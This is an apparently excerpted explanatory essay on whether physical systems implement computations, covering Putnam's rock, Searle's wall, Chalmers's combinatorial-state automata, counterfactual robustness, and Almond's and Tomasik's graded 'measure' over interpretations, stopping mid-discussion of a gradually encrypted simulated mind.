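# Measure over minds: graded validity for computational interpretations

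## Why a computational theory of mind needs a rule for interpretations

Computationalism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for having a mind. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) calls its central claim computational sufficiency, which says that any physical system that implements a machine from a certain class of abstract machines has a mind. On this view, a brain supports a mind because of the computation its neurons carry out, and electronic circuits that did the same computation would support the same mind. The substrate, or what the system is physically made of, makes no difference in itself.

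On a computational theory of mind, whether an object has a mind depends on which computations it carries out. This is hard to settle because physical objects have temperatures, voltages and positions, while computations have symbols and rules. Connecting the two requires an interpretation, a rule that maps the physical states of a system to the states of a computation, and any object has a great many possible interpretations. Many philosophers have looked for a test that separates valid interpretations from invalid ones. A few writers have proposed instead that validity comes in degrees, so that a mind can exist to a greater or lesser extent, or with more or less "measure", depending on how good the interpretation that reveals it is.

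### Implementation as a mapping

Implementation is the relation between a physical system and a computation that the system really carries out. Rapaport (2005), in *Implementation is semantic interpretation*, compares it to the relation between a performance and a musical score. The score is an abstraction, the orchestra is a medium, and the performance implements the score in that medium. A pianist can implement much the same score in a different medium, the piano.

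Computations move between media even more easily. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, Searle cites examples from writers who welcome this freedom. Ned Block described logic gates made of cats, mice and cheese, where a cat straining at its leash pulls a gate open. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined a group of pigeons acting as a Turing machine by pecking. A Turing machine is an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of instructions.

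The oldest and simplest account of what must be true of the pigeons for them to implement the machine comes from Hilary Putnam's papers of the 1960s. Philosophers now call it the simple mapping account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives two conditions. First, the system's physical states must map to the states of the computation. Second, the physical changes must mirror the computational ones. If the rules of the computation lead from state 0 to state 1, then whenever the system is in a physical state that maps to 0, it must next go into one that maps to 1.

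The encyclopedia's example is a rock warming in the morning sun, its temperature rising from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through the states 0101. Under the simple mapping account, it has then implemented that run of a trivial machine that alternates between 0 and 1.

*Computation in Context* (2024) points out that the account is attractive because it needs only the familiar notion of a structure-preserving map and fits a wide range of computational models. But it constrains the map too little. A rock has far more physical states than a simple machine has computational ones, so the map has to assign many physical states to the same computational state, and the account does not limit which ones.

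### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Putnam himself used this freedom to argue against computationalism. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), he offered a proof that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti 2017, *What is a physical realization*). A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states and a table that fixes which state follows which. An open system is one that outside influences can reach, which covers practically everything.

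Chalmers reconstructs the proof step by step, using the example of a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. The proof depends mainly on a physical premise that Putnam calls the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, which says that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state at two different times. Putnam's reason is that electromagnetic and gravitational signals from some natural clock constantly reach the rock and change it slightly. If we divide the seven minutes into one-minute intervals, we can let s1 be the set of all total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. Because the rock never repeats a state, these sets do not overlap.

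Next, Putnam picks an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, so over seven steps it has to run ABABABA. He defines a physical state *a* as "being in s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and a physical state *b* as "being in s2 or s4 or s6", then maps *a* to A and *b* to B. Over the seven minutes the rock goes through *abababa*, as the automaton's table requires.

The argument does not depend on the rock or on the choice of automaton. Even for a machine with a thousand states and a complicated table, we can work out the sequence of states it would pass through, divide the rock's morning into one interval for each step, and group the intervals that correspond to the same machine state. Putnam also argued that each physical state causes the next. Chalmers disputes this, and his main reply is that the rock would not have followed the machine's table if its surroundings had been slightly different.

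The theorem covers only automata without inputs and outputs. Putnam gets a weaker result if the mapping must also respect fixed physical inputs and outputs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a system then implements every automaton that would produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and there are still infinitely many of these. Adding this requirement only partly helps computationalists, because many of them would grant a mind to a simulated person in a sealed virtual world, and such a simulation is an automaton without inputs or outputs.

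Searle reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He argued that, on the textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same formal structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running any program, including whatever program the brain runs. Searle called this universal realizability. He gave no proof, as Schweizer (2019) points out in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, but Jack Copeland supplied one in 1996. William Lycan had published an earlier version of the idea in 1981, reporting Ian Hinckfuss's suggestion that the microscopic activity in a pail of water might, by chance, briefly realise a human program.

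Searle did not rely much on the wall example, and he thought a tighter definition of computation could probably block universal realizability. His deeper objection was that computational states are not in the physics at all, since a physical state counts as a 0 or a 1 only relative to somebody who assigns it that role. A tighter definition does not answer that objection. So a computationalist who wants minds to be matters of fact needs a rule that gives sensible results for walls and also rests on something other than an observer's preferences.

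### Three moments in a gas

We can build one of these mappings by hand using a set-up that Brian Tomasik, an essayist on ethics and consciousness, describes on his website Reducing Suffering. It consists of five gas molecules, three moments in time, and a Turing machine that uses only three squares of tape. Five numbers describe it completely at any moment: one for the contents of each square, one for the machine's internal state, and one for the position of its reading head.

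Suppose the machine adds 1 to a binary number. It starts on the rightmost square in a state called "carry". If it reads a 1 in that state, it writes a 0 and moves one square left. If it reads a 0, it writes a 1 and halts. Given 001 (binary for one), it passes through three configurations and stops with 010 (two).

Now let the gas drift. At each moment every molecule is somewhere, and the interpretation consists of declaring what its being exactly there means:

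| | Molecule 1 (square 1) | Molecule 2 (square 2) | Molecule 3 (square 3) | Molecule 4 (internal state) | Molecule 5 (head) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First moment | 0 | 0 | 1 | carry | square 3 |
| Second moment | 0 | 0 | 0 | carry | square 2 |
| Third moment | 0 | 1 | 0 | halt | square 2 |

Molecule 3, for instance, is at one precise point at the first moment, and we declare that this point means "square 3 holds a 1". A moment later the molecule has moved, and we declare that the new point means "square 3 holds a 0". As long as the molecules keep moving to new positions, no declaration contradicts another, and under this interpretation the gas has added one and one.

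With different entries in the table, the same fifteen positions would serve equally well for subtraction, or for a machine that does nothing sensible. To fill in the table for addition, somebody had to work out the addition first. Copeland made this kind of complaint against Putnam and Searle. He argued that their mappings are drawn up after the computation is already known, and that the person who draws up the mapping does all the computing. The table also has no fourth row. If the machine ran for another step, the table would need five more entries, and a million more steps would need five million.

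In a desktop computer, by contrast, a high voltage means 1 and a low voltage means 0. This one short rule applies to every memory cell at every moment, and it still works for computations that nobody has thought of yet. That is probably why most people feel that the computer really adds and the gas does not, but it is hard to turn this intuition into a principle.

### The dilemma and two ways to answer it

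Schweizer lays out the argument against computationalism as a contradiction between premises. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. A bucket of water does not have a mind.
2. Any system that implements the right computation has a mind.
3. A system implements a computation whenever some mapping takes its states to the states of the computation in the right order.
4. There is such a mapping between the bucket and the computation that the human brain carries out.

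At least one of these claims has to be given up. Putnam took his theorem to show that computation cannot be the foundation of a theory of mind, so he gave up the second. Schweizer also gives it up, but for different reasons. He points out that chemistry and geology have no comparable sufficiency thesis, and he thinks a cognitive system must also interact with the real world in rich ways that a bucket does not. His position is reasonable, but it is not a form of computationalism.

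A computationalist who accepts the fourth premise has to choose between the first and the third. Either minds are everywhere, or some interpretations must be excluded or discounted.

Giving up the first premise has more extreme consequences than traditional panpsychism, on which a rock has perhaps some faint experience. If universal realizability were true, every rock would have every experience that any computation can produce, including both the happiest life and the most wretched. As long as any rocks existed, nothing anyone did could change which experiences exist. A person would also have no reason to think that she was a human being with a brain rather than a pattern in some rock. These consequences may not refute universal realizability, but a theory of mind that accepted it could explain almost nothing.

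That leaves the third premise. One response is to turn the simple mapping account into a stricter yes-or-no test by adding conditions that rocks and buckets fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several such tests. Some require the mapping to hold in circumstances that did not arise, some require real causal links between the physical states, and some require physical states that share a label to resemble each other. The rock in the sun fails most of these tests, because a rock at temperature T in the evening cools instead of warming to T+1. Chalmers's test, the best known, also requires the parts of the computation to correspond to separate parts of the system.

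The search for a test continues. In *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, Kersten (2026) reviews a book-length attempt from 2024. Anderson and Piccinini's key condition is that a physical state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it stands for. The warming rock fails because its temperature carries too much. Someone who knows that the rock is at T+2 knows that this is the second 0 in the run, but someone who knows only that the symbol is 0 does not know which 0 it is. Anderson and Piccinini grade interpretations as weak, robust or strong, but they still draw a line by denying that a system with only weak interpretations computes. They also doubt that computation is enough for consciousness, so even if their account fully succeeded, it would not give the computationalist what she needs.

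The other response is to keep every interpretation and give each one a weight. The gas would then implement addition, but only to a minute degree. Tomasik proposes this and credits Paul Almond, an independent writer on minds and computation, as the inspiration. He finds a related idea in the work of the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats the naturalness of a realization as a matter of degree.

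Almond gave one of his reasons in the comments under steven0461's blog post *Taking Occam Seriously* (2009). Another commenter, SilasBarta, had argued that an interpreter elaborate enough to find WordStar in a wall is itself running WordStar, with the wall as background noise. Almond replied that he would also have to run some algorithm on SilasBarta's brain to find the mind there. The brain needs much less interpretation than the wall, but if finding any mind requires some interpretation, it is hard to see what would set the exact amount at which a mind stops being real.

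This seems right as far as it goes, though a defender of tests can reply that many real distinctions have unclear boundaries. Defenders of the graded answer also have to explain what it could mean for a mind to exist to degree one in a thousand.

### Measure and self-locating probability

In mathematics, a measure assigns non-negative numbers to collections of things so that the number for two separate collections together is the sum of their numbers. Length, area and mass are measures, and so is probability, which is a measure whose total is 1. In debates about minds, a measure is a non-negative weight that a writer gives to an interpretation, a mind or an experience. Writers take this weight to mean either how much of the thing there is or how strongly a person should expect to be it.

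The expectation reading needs self-locating probability, which is the probability a person gives to being one rather than another of several observers who all have the same evidence. Ordinary uncertainty is about what the world is like, but a person might know everything relevant about the world and still not know which of several people in it she is.

In Almond's example from the same thread, a person learns that she is now software. A billion computers are running identical simulations in which she is about to open a box and see a red ball. One more computer is running a simulation in which the ball will be blue. If every simulation counts equally, the probability of blue is one in a billion and one. Almond says she should presume that she is more likely to be in a red simulation.

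A commenter called loqi objected to this way of counting. On loqi's view, a mind has no location of its own and only its implementations have locations, so being on computer A and being on computer B are not rival possibilities when the two run identical programs. Some people who hold that copies don't count conclude that red and blue are equally likely. Almond replied by asking what "identical" means. One machine might hold a switch at 11.964 volts and another at 11.985 volts, with both values standing for the same binary digit. The machines run the same program only if we ignore the difference in voltage. His reply shows that deciding whether two things are copies already takes an interpretation, so somebody who refuses to count copies still needs a rule for choosing an interpretation. It doesn't prove that a billion machines deserve a billion times the weight.

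Replacing head counts with measures is a small change. Suppose there is one red simulation and one blue, and the blue one appears only under a strained interpretation that has a thousandth of the weight. Then the probability of being in the blue simulation is 0.001 divided by 1.001, or about 0.1%. Almond says explicitly that a low measure has no effect on how things feel from the inside, so the person in the blue simulation would not find her experience faint or patchy.

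### Program length as a source of weights

The most common source of those thousandths is the length of computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, K for short, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the string on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine. The value of K depends on that choice. A million zeros have a low K because a very short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million, because writing the sequence out is about the shortest way to give it. There are fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, so fewer than one in every 2^k strings of n bits can have a description that saves more than k bits. No algorithm can compute K for every string. Finding a short program that produces a string only shows that K is no larger than that program's length.

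To apply this to interpretations, Tomasik suggests treating an interpretation as a program that takes a complete description of the physical system and outputs the matching description of the computation at each time step. K is the length of the shortest program that does this, and the interpretation might then get a weight proportional to 2^−K, so each extra bit halves the weight. If one interpretation takes 100 bits and another takes 130, the first weighs 2^30 (a little over a billion) times as much.

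The desktop computer's voltage rule does well by this standard, and the gas table does badly because it grows with every step. But K never has to be much larger than the length of the shortest program for the computation's history, since a program could ignore the gas, run the adding machine from scratch and print the right configurations. If an interpretation is that long, using the gas has not made the computation any shorter to describe. Yet 2^−K is never zero. Under this scheme, Searle's wall contains a human mind, but with a weight so small that it would hardly ever matter to anybody's expectations.

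This weight is closely related to the universal distribution, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s as a general method of prediction. The weight 2^−K depends only on the shortest program that outputs a string, while the universal distribution sums 2^−L over every program that outputs it, where L is the program's length. Suppose, unrealistically, that only three programs output some string, one of 3 bits and two of 5 bits. The universal distribution gives the string a weight of 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32, or 3/16, compared with 1/8 from the shortest program alone.

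A string's weight under this sum is the chance that the reference machine prints the string and stops when its program is a stream of random coin tosses. The usual definition keeps the total over all strings at or below 1 by not allowing any complete program to be the beginning of a longer one. Under the same convention, the sum and 2^−K never differ by more than a constant factor, so a string with a high weight always has a short program. Adding up the programs still changes how to understand what a measure counts. Almond similarly explains that a hard-to-find mind has less measure because a smaller proportion of all the algorithms that might find it actually do.

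## Chalmers's test for valid and invalid interpretations

If a yes-or-no test could separate the desktop computer from the gas, there would be little need for graded weights. Chalmers's test mainly requires that the physical system follow the computation's rules reliably, even in situations that never come up, and that separate parts of the computation correspond to separate parts of the system.

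### Reliable transitions

Suppose an automaton's table contains the rule "A leads to B". The rock in Putnam's proof satisfies this rule only in the sense that a state labelled B came next every time the rock was in a state labelled A. Chalmers asks for what he calls a strong conditional, meaning that if the system were in a state labelled A, however it got there, it would go into a state labelled B. He compares this to a law of nature. If bodies attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of some unusual circumstance, that would not be a law of gravity.

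The rock falls short in two ways. First, its transitions are not reliable, because a passing cloud could have pushed it into some other state at 12:03. Second, Putnam's mapping covers only a trace, the record of the automaton's single run during those seven minutes. The table allows for many other runs, and if it has a rule such as "C leads to D" for a state the automaton never reached, nothing in the rock corresponds to C.

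This second failing is a lack of counterfactual robustness. Chalmers thinks robustness matters for minds because a cognitive system must at least be able to function in more than one way. A wind-up toy, or perhaps a videotape of his life, could go through the same sequence of states as he did without being a cognitive system.

But Chalmers repairs Putnam's proof himself, showing that robustness is easy to achieve. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that steps reliably through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays in whatever position it has. With the dial at 1, we map the clock's successive states to the run that the automaton actually makes. With the dial at 2, we map the clock's first state to the unvisited state C, and the clock states that follow to D and its successors. If the dial had been at 2, the rock would have gone reliably from C to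 D. With more dial positions, we can cover every state in the table, so any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs.

Automata with inputs are harder to fake, because the same state can lead to different successors depending on the input. A system can still fake one if it has what Chalmers calls an input memory, a part that records every input so far. Each history of inputs then leaves the system in a different physical state, and we can label that state with whatever state the automaton would have reached after the same history. Chalmers imagines one machine that outputs 0 whatever it receives, and another that works out whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If we add a dial and an input memory to the first machine, it implements the second. By the same reasoning, any two people who behaved alike would have the same mental life if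 they both carried a video camera and a dial.

### Combinatorial-state automata

Chalmers blames these results on the simplicity of finite automata, whose states are single labels with no internal structure. The states of brains and computer memories have many parts that affect one another. He therefore switches to combinatorial-state automata, or CSAs. A CSA's state is a list of values, one for each component, and the CSA's rules specify how each component's next value depends on the current values and inputs. A Turing machine, for example, becomes a CSA with one component for the internal state of its head and one for each square of the tape.

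Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, defines implementation for these automata. We must be able to divide the system's internal state into components and map the values of each to values of the matching component of the CSA, with similar mappings for inputs and outputs. For every rule of the CSA, a physical state and input that map to the rule's starting point must reliably cause a state and output that map to the rule's result. Each component must also have its own region of the system.

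A two-bit counter shows what this adds. Each press of its one button adds 1, so the count goes from 00 to 01, 10, 11 and back to 00. Without a press, the count stays the same. In terms of components, the right bit flips at every press, and the left bit flips only if the right bit was 1 just before the press.

Suppose somebody presses the button three times, so the counter runs from 00 to 11. Meanwhile, a rock passes through four states, which we map to the four counts in order. The counter has four states and two possible inputs (press or no press), so it has eight rules, and the rock has matched three of them. We could count tapping the rock as pressing the button, but without the second tap the rock would still have moved to its next state, whereas the counter would have stayed at 01.

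Now let us be generous and suppose that somebody taps at every step and that each half of the rock is a perfect clock. The left half steps through L1, L2, L3 and L4, and the right half through R1, R2, R3 and R4. We map the halves to the two bits like this:

| Step | Left half | Left bit | Right half | Right bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L1 | 0 | R1 | 0 |
| 2 | L2 | 0 | R2 | 1 |
| 3 | L3 | 1 | R3 | 0 |
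| 4 | L4 | 1 | R4 | 1 |

The actual run comes out correctly, and each bit has its own region. But to pass the test, the rock must also count correctly from combinations that did not occur, such as the left half in L1 and the right half in R2. That combination maps to 01, so the next count has to be 10. Instead, the halves would move on to L2 and R3, which map to 00. Changing the labels does not help, because the left bit of a counter must respond to the right bit, and the left half of this rock moves on in the same way whatever the right half is doing. In an electronic counter, a wire connects the two circuits, so if an engineer forces the right bit to 1, the left bit flips at the next press.

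The test quickly becomes harder to pass as automata get larger. Chalmers considers a CSA with a thousand components that can each take ten values, and so 10^1000 possible states. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states has the right causal relations at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000), since each state has to lead to the correct successor. The same reasoning gives one in 4^8, or 65,536, for the two-bit counter. These odds are for one chosen set of physical states, and someone determined to find a counter in a rock could try many sets. Even so, Chalmers seems right that no ordinary rock will implement anything as complicated as a brain.

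The test does not depend on what the components are made of. Chalmers imagines a CSA with one component for each neuron in a brain. A computer that simulates the brain neuron by neuron has a memory location for each neuron, and the voltages in these locations affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons do. To argue that the computer would have the same experiences as the brain, he imagines replacing the neurons one at a time with parts that do the same job. If the final system had no experience, experience would have to fade during the replacement while the system kept functioning exactly as before, which he finds implausible. The argument also applies to a simulated person in a sealed virtual world, because a CSA without inputs or outputs can still have a demanding internal structure.

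### False implementations that pass

Chalmers found one kind of invalid interpretation that passes his test. Suppose a machine has three components, each holding a string of symbols. At every step, each component joins all three strings and the latest input into one string and stores the result. Every string then records the machine's whole previous state, so we can label it with whatever value the CSA requires, even though the components affect one another. But the strings triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times longer. A machine that imitated a brain this way would become larger than the known universe within a fraction of a second of brain activity.

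The test therefore gives sensible results for anything that could physically exist. But Chalmers thinks the exploding machine would not really carry out the computation, so he concludes that his account needs a further condition. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each of the CSA's transitions but leaves the details open. Anderson and Piccinini's condition that physical and computational states must match in information may fill this gap, because a string that records the machine's entire history carries far more information than a component with two or ten possible values.

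Sprevak argues that Chalmers's account is not general enough, leaves certain key relations unclear and fails to block the triviality arguments. Shagrir points out that existing theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow one system to implement several complex automata at once, so a computationalist may have to say that the system has several minds. Chalmers accepts this for a computer that runs two sophisticated AI programs, and suggests that a mind belongs to the combination of a system and an automaton. Shagrir thinks such cases count against computational sufficiency.

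### Branches that never run

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues against the robustness requirement. He grants for the sake of argument that a robot, R1, has experiences because of the program it runs. R1 is looking at a red square and repeatedly reporting its colour. One branch point at a time, Bishop deletes the sequences of states that the robot never enters on this input, until he reaches R2, a robot with a single unbranching sequence. If experience requires robustness, R1 sees red and R2 sees nothing, so the experience must change somewhere in between. But each robot differs from the previous one only in lacking states that it would never have entered.

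Tomasik makes the same point on Reducing Suffering with a Python program R, which we suppose to be conscious when it runs on a particular input X. A toy version, where X is a red square, might look like this:

```python
# R
colour = read_sensor()
if colour == "red":
    see_red()
else:
    see_blue()

# R'
colour = "red"
if colour == "red":
    see_red()
else:
    see_blue()

# R''
see_red()
```

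R′ hard-codes the sensor reading, and R″ also removes the test and the unused branch. In a realistic program, `see_red()` would contain many branches, which we could prune in the same way. When the square is red, all three programs do almost the same work, but Tomasik takes Chalmers's view to imply that R″ is still less conscious than R. He notes that R does perform a few extra operations for branching. Some processors also use speculative execution, starting on a branch before determining whether it is needed. On such a processor, R might execute part of the blue branch.

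According to Bishop, Chalmers replies that the system in his own replacement argument stays sensitive to its input throughout, while R2 merely acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop answers that a fault could leave R1's frame store, which holds the camera's image, permanently showing a red square. R1 would then also be insensitive to its surroundings, but its program would read the same numbers as before, so its experience should not change.

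This answer is not very convincing. Chalmers had already discussed people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, and argued that we should move the boundary of the system inward, since their brains would still respond if something stimulated the visual cortex. In the same way, the damaged R1 would report blue if its frame store held a blue square, but R2 would not.

The deletions are harder to explain away, because it is hard to believe that a robot's experience depends on code it never runs. But they don't prove Bishop's conclusion that if the robot has experiences, then so does any open physical system. R″ still runs on a computer in which each step reliably causes the next and the contents of one memory cell affect another, and the molecules in a wall do not have these relations. A computationalist could concede that unused branches are irrelevant and still require reliable steps and interacting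 parts in the actual run.

### Idle machinery

Two programs can go through the same states and still carry out different computations. Standish (2016), in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, gives the example of one program that applies OR to two registers and another that applies AND. If both registers hold a 1, both programs produce 1, and they differ only in what they would have done with other values. So a theory that ties experience to computation might have to treat two systems differently even though everything that happened in them was the same.

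Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, turns this into an argument against any computational theory of consciousness. He starts from what he calls the supervenience thesis, that a system's conscious state during a period depends entirely on its physical activity during that period. Placing an inert object near the system therefore cannot create, alter or remove an experience if the two never interact. Maudlin argues that this thesis conflicts with two claims a computationalist has to make. The first is that running the right program on the right data is enough for a given experience, and the second is that a system has the experience only if it is performing some nontrivial computation.

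Standish summarises the machine that Maudlin uses to bring out the conflict. A machine called Klara carries out a conscious computation, and a second machine, Olympia, only replays a recording of Klara's states. Olympia's activity is trivial, and it would play the same recording even if one of the states had been different. To fix this, Maudlin attaches a copy of Klara to every step of the recording. Each copy has already advanced to that step and would take over if anything deviated. Olympia now has the right counterfactuals, but nothing ever deviates, so the copies never run. If this robustness determined whether Olympia was conscious, we could switch its consciousness on and off by connecting and disconnecting the copies.

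Maudlin's argument does not rely on the feeling that strange materials cannot be conscious. He finds it incomprehensible that water in pipes could give rise to a toothache, but he finds it just as incomprehensible that neurons could. Chalmers did not answer him in the 1996 paper. In a note, he acknowledged that counterfactual conditionals are an essential part of computational organisation and said that Maudlin's argument needed separate treatment.

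Colin Klein's reply keeps both computationalism and the idea that experience depends on activity. He treats implementation as a matter of dispositions. A glass is brittle because of its internal structure, whether or not there is another glass beside it. Similarly, Klein holds that computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material doing the computing, so extra structure beside it is unnecessary. On this view, a system can implement a program on some inputs without being able to handle all possible inputs.

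This seems to be the best way out for a computationalist. It allows R″ to count as running R's program on a red square, and it makes Olympia's idle copies irrelevant. It does not settle whether Olympia without the copies computes anything. Standish reports that Klein later argued that Olympia is an oracle machine, one that gets answers from outside its own workings, in this case from the output of an earlier computation. Klein denies that consciousness could depend on an oracle machine's computation. Standish thinks that the idle copies would not be idle if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics were true, because they would be running in other branches, but this only helps people who accept that interpretation.

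### Where the test admits degrees

Klein's reply creates a problem for anyone who wants a yes-or-no test. If a system does not have to handle every input, the test must specify how many inputs are enough. A two-bit counter with a fault that makes it stick at 11 still obeys seven of its eight rules, and most people would call it a faulty counter. R″, by contrast, handles only one input. Counting rules is also a crude measure, because some inputs matter much more than others.

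Reliability raises a similar problem. Chalmers requires the transitions to happen in "all (or perhaps most) situations", and he leaves open whether to make an exception for extraordinary circumstances. No real object meets the stricter version, since a hammer blow can interrupt a brain or a laptop. The reliability required also depends on how long the computation lasts. A counter with a 99% chance of handling each press correctly has about a 97% chance of getting through three presses without an error, but only about a 0.004% chance of getting through a thousand.

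The test also depends on how finely we divide the system, which the formalism does not specify. If we treat the whole brain as a single component, the CSA becomes an ordinary finite automaton, and the problem with clocks and dials returns. If we use one component for each molecule, a computer that simulates only the neurons no longer passes. This choice therefore determines how easily a mind can move from one substrate to another. In a footnote, Tomasik mentions Curtis Brown's objection that a CSA can carry out any computation in a single step, because its rules can be as complicated as we like.

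Even the requirement of separate regions is flexible. In a computer with virtual memory, a value can sit in different physical places at different times while a pointer keeps track of it. Chalmers suggests a weaker form of independence might be enough. He says his notion of implementation "is not written in stone" and that people might tighten or loosen it for various purposes. This flexibility is harmless when describing a computer, but more awkward when deciding whether somebody inside the computer is in pain.

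Chalmers did not want to rely on how natural an interpretation is. He doubted that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural physical states could separate valid interpretations from invalid ones, and he thought the distinction had to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter. But his suggestion about uniform causal mechanisms seems to need the same kind of distinction, because calling one mechanism uniform and another a patchwork requires some standard of similarity.

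In *Triviality arguments against functionalism* (2009), Godfrey-Smith limits his "gradient distinction between more and less natural realizations", as Tomasik quotes it, to systems with the right inputs and outputs. In *Online Papers*, he summarises the worry that a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour. The restriction helps with the first half of this worry by excluding walls. The gradient helps with the second half because it can rank systems that behave alike. The machine that always outputs 0, with its dial and input memory, would presumably be a very unnatural realisation of the prime tester.

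Anderson and Piccinini's grades of weak, robust and strong interpretations combine a scale with a cut-off, while Tomasik uses only a scale. He treats Chalmers's requirement as the extreme case in which an interpretation gets a weight of zero unless the system would have carried out every branch of the computation. He prefers to let a lack of reliability or robustness lower the weight.

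## Almond's mind that hides itself

Tomasik took the idea of a scale from Paul Almond, who asked what happens to a mind that slowly becomes harder to find. Almond had worked as a programmer and computing teacher. He published his essays on his own website, which went offline in 2013, but Reducing Suffering links to archived copies. They include the seven-part series "Minds, Substrate, Measure and Value", which begins with "Substrate Dependence" and ends with "Convergence on the Mathematical Universe". The third part is "The Problem of Arbitrariness of Interpretation". Almond defended the series in the 2009 discussion under steven0461's blog post, where he also presented the case of the hidden mind.

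### Encrypting a mind one step at a time

Almond imagines a mind and its virtual world running as a single program that gradually encrypts itself. Each step makes it slightly harder for anyone to realise that a mind is there, and the steps never end. Almond asks when the mind ceases to exist.

The early steps could be mild. At first, a high voltage might mean 1 everywhere in the computer's memory. Then the software reverses the meaning of every second memory cell, and later it starts shuffling the cells according to a formula. An engineer who inspected the memory would soon see only noise, although somebody with the right rule could still work out what the simulated person was looking at. Every step can be reversed without losing information, so it is hard to identify one that could have killed the simulated person.

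Ordinary encryption would not hide the mind completely, because a computer usually has to decrypt data before working on it, and the mind's states would briefly appear unencrypted in the processor. Fully homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, a mailing-list post, describes how this could work for a brain simulation. A programmer turns the simulation into a circuit of logic gates, converts the gates into additions and multiplications, and replaces these with versions that work on encrypted numbers. A person could then give a stranger an encrypted file of her brain state. The stranger would compute a year of the brain's activity without being able to read any of it, and the person would decrypt the result.

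The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked in a talk whether such a simulation would be conscious if the key was lost (*Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*). jessicata (2025) argues in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* that if digital computers are conscious, so are their homomorphically encrypted versions. By contrast, *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) uses a simplified version of the same technique to argue that no algorithm can generate experiences indistinguishable from those of a particular human.

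Chalmers's test seems to give the same answer as jessicata, at least for schemes that encrypt each bit separately. Each original bit has an encrypted counterpart in its own part of the memory, and the counterparts affect one another in the same pattern as the originals did. The mapping between them uses the key, but the test doesn't require anyone to know it. The case is a problem for his test too, but only if the encryption changes gradually. Some schemes pack many values into one encrypted block. If the software kept re-encrypting itself with more values in each block, the separate regions that Chalmers requires would gradually disappear, and it would be hard to say at which step the mind disappeared too.

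### The cut-off at 10^21 bits

The obvious cut-off is the point where the program that finds the mind becomes as long as the program that is the mind. Almond considers a mind that corresponds to a program of 10^21 bits. He finds it hard to believe that this mind would be conscious if a program of 10^21 bits could find it, but would cease to exist if finding it took a program one bit longer.

SilasBarta replied that, by Occam's razor, someone who needs 10^21 + 1 bits to extract a known program of 10^21 bits has probably just written a program one bit too long. She has no reason to think she found a naturally occurring copy. SilasBarta also asked what Almond would think of a "computer" that came with instructions to check every answer by hand.

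Almond agreed that he would want his money back. But he would also want it back if the analysis took 10^21 − 1 bits, because he would still be doing practically all of the computer's work. He would have become dissatisfied gradually, long before that point. steven0461 agreed with him that the cut-off seemed to involve an unreasonable jump at one level of complexity.

Almond also disagreed about Occam's razor. He thinks it should limit what we accept as existing intrinsically, not how much exists in total. For example, he wouldn't count the razor against the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which has a great many worlds but no separate rule for eliminating all but one. He thinks a special length for finding programs would be the kind of extra postulate we should avoid.

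SilasBarta raised another objection, which doesn't depend on absolute length. To keep finding WordStar in a wall, we have to keep expanding the interpretation as time passes, as with the gas table, whereas the interpretation of a desktop computer stays the same.

Almond replied that we might only want to say that a computation ran for ten seconds. A fixed interpretation, however complex, can cover those ten seconds, and we may not care what happens afterwards. He added that a forced interpretation could also exploit structure in an object instead of random motion. His first reply seems right for any mind with a finite life, because a finite table is always enough. This reduces SilasBarta's point to the number of bits the interpretation needs for each extra second, which is a matter of degree. The objection also doesn't apply to the encrypted mind, since a single key can work for as long as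 the program runs.

### Red balls, blue balls and partial minds

SilasBarta was willing to accept that implementation comes in degrees of a different sort. He proposed using mutual information, which is how much we learn about one thing by finding out about another, to decide what counts as an implementation. If we can learn something about an algorithm's results from the results of a physical process, the process would count as at least a partial implementation of the algorithm.

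Almond said he had held a similar view in the 1990s, when he thought the finding algorithm somehow detracted from whatever it found. He gave it up because it left no clearly defined algorithm running. If a program F finds a mind X and is partly responsible for X, then only a "partial version of X" exists before F finds it. Brains also need some interpretation, so every living person would be partial too. Almond wondered what it would be like for the encrypted mind to become more and more partial. He thinks this difficulty disappears if the mind stays whole and only its measure decreases.

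To show why the decrease matters, Almond returned to the red and blue balls, this time with one red simulation and one blue. Before the person opens the box, somebody encrypts the blue simulation a little and asks how strongly she expects to see blue, then encrypts it a little more and asks again.

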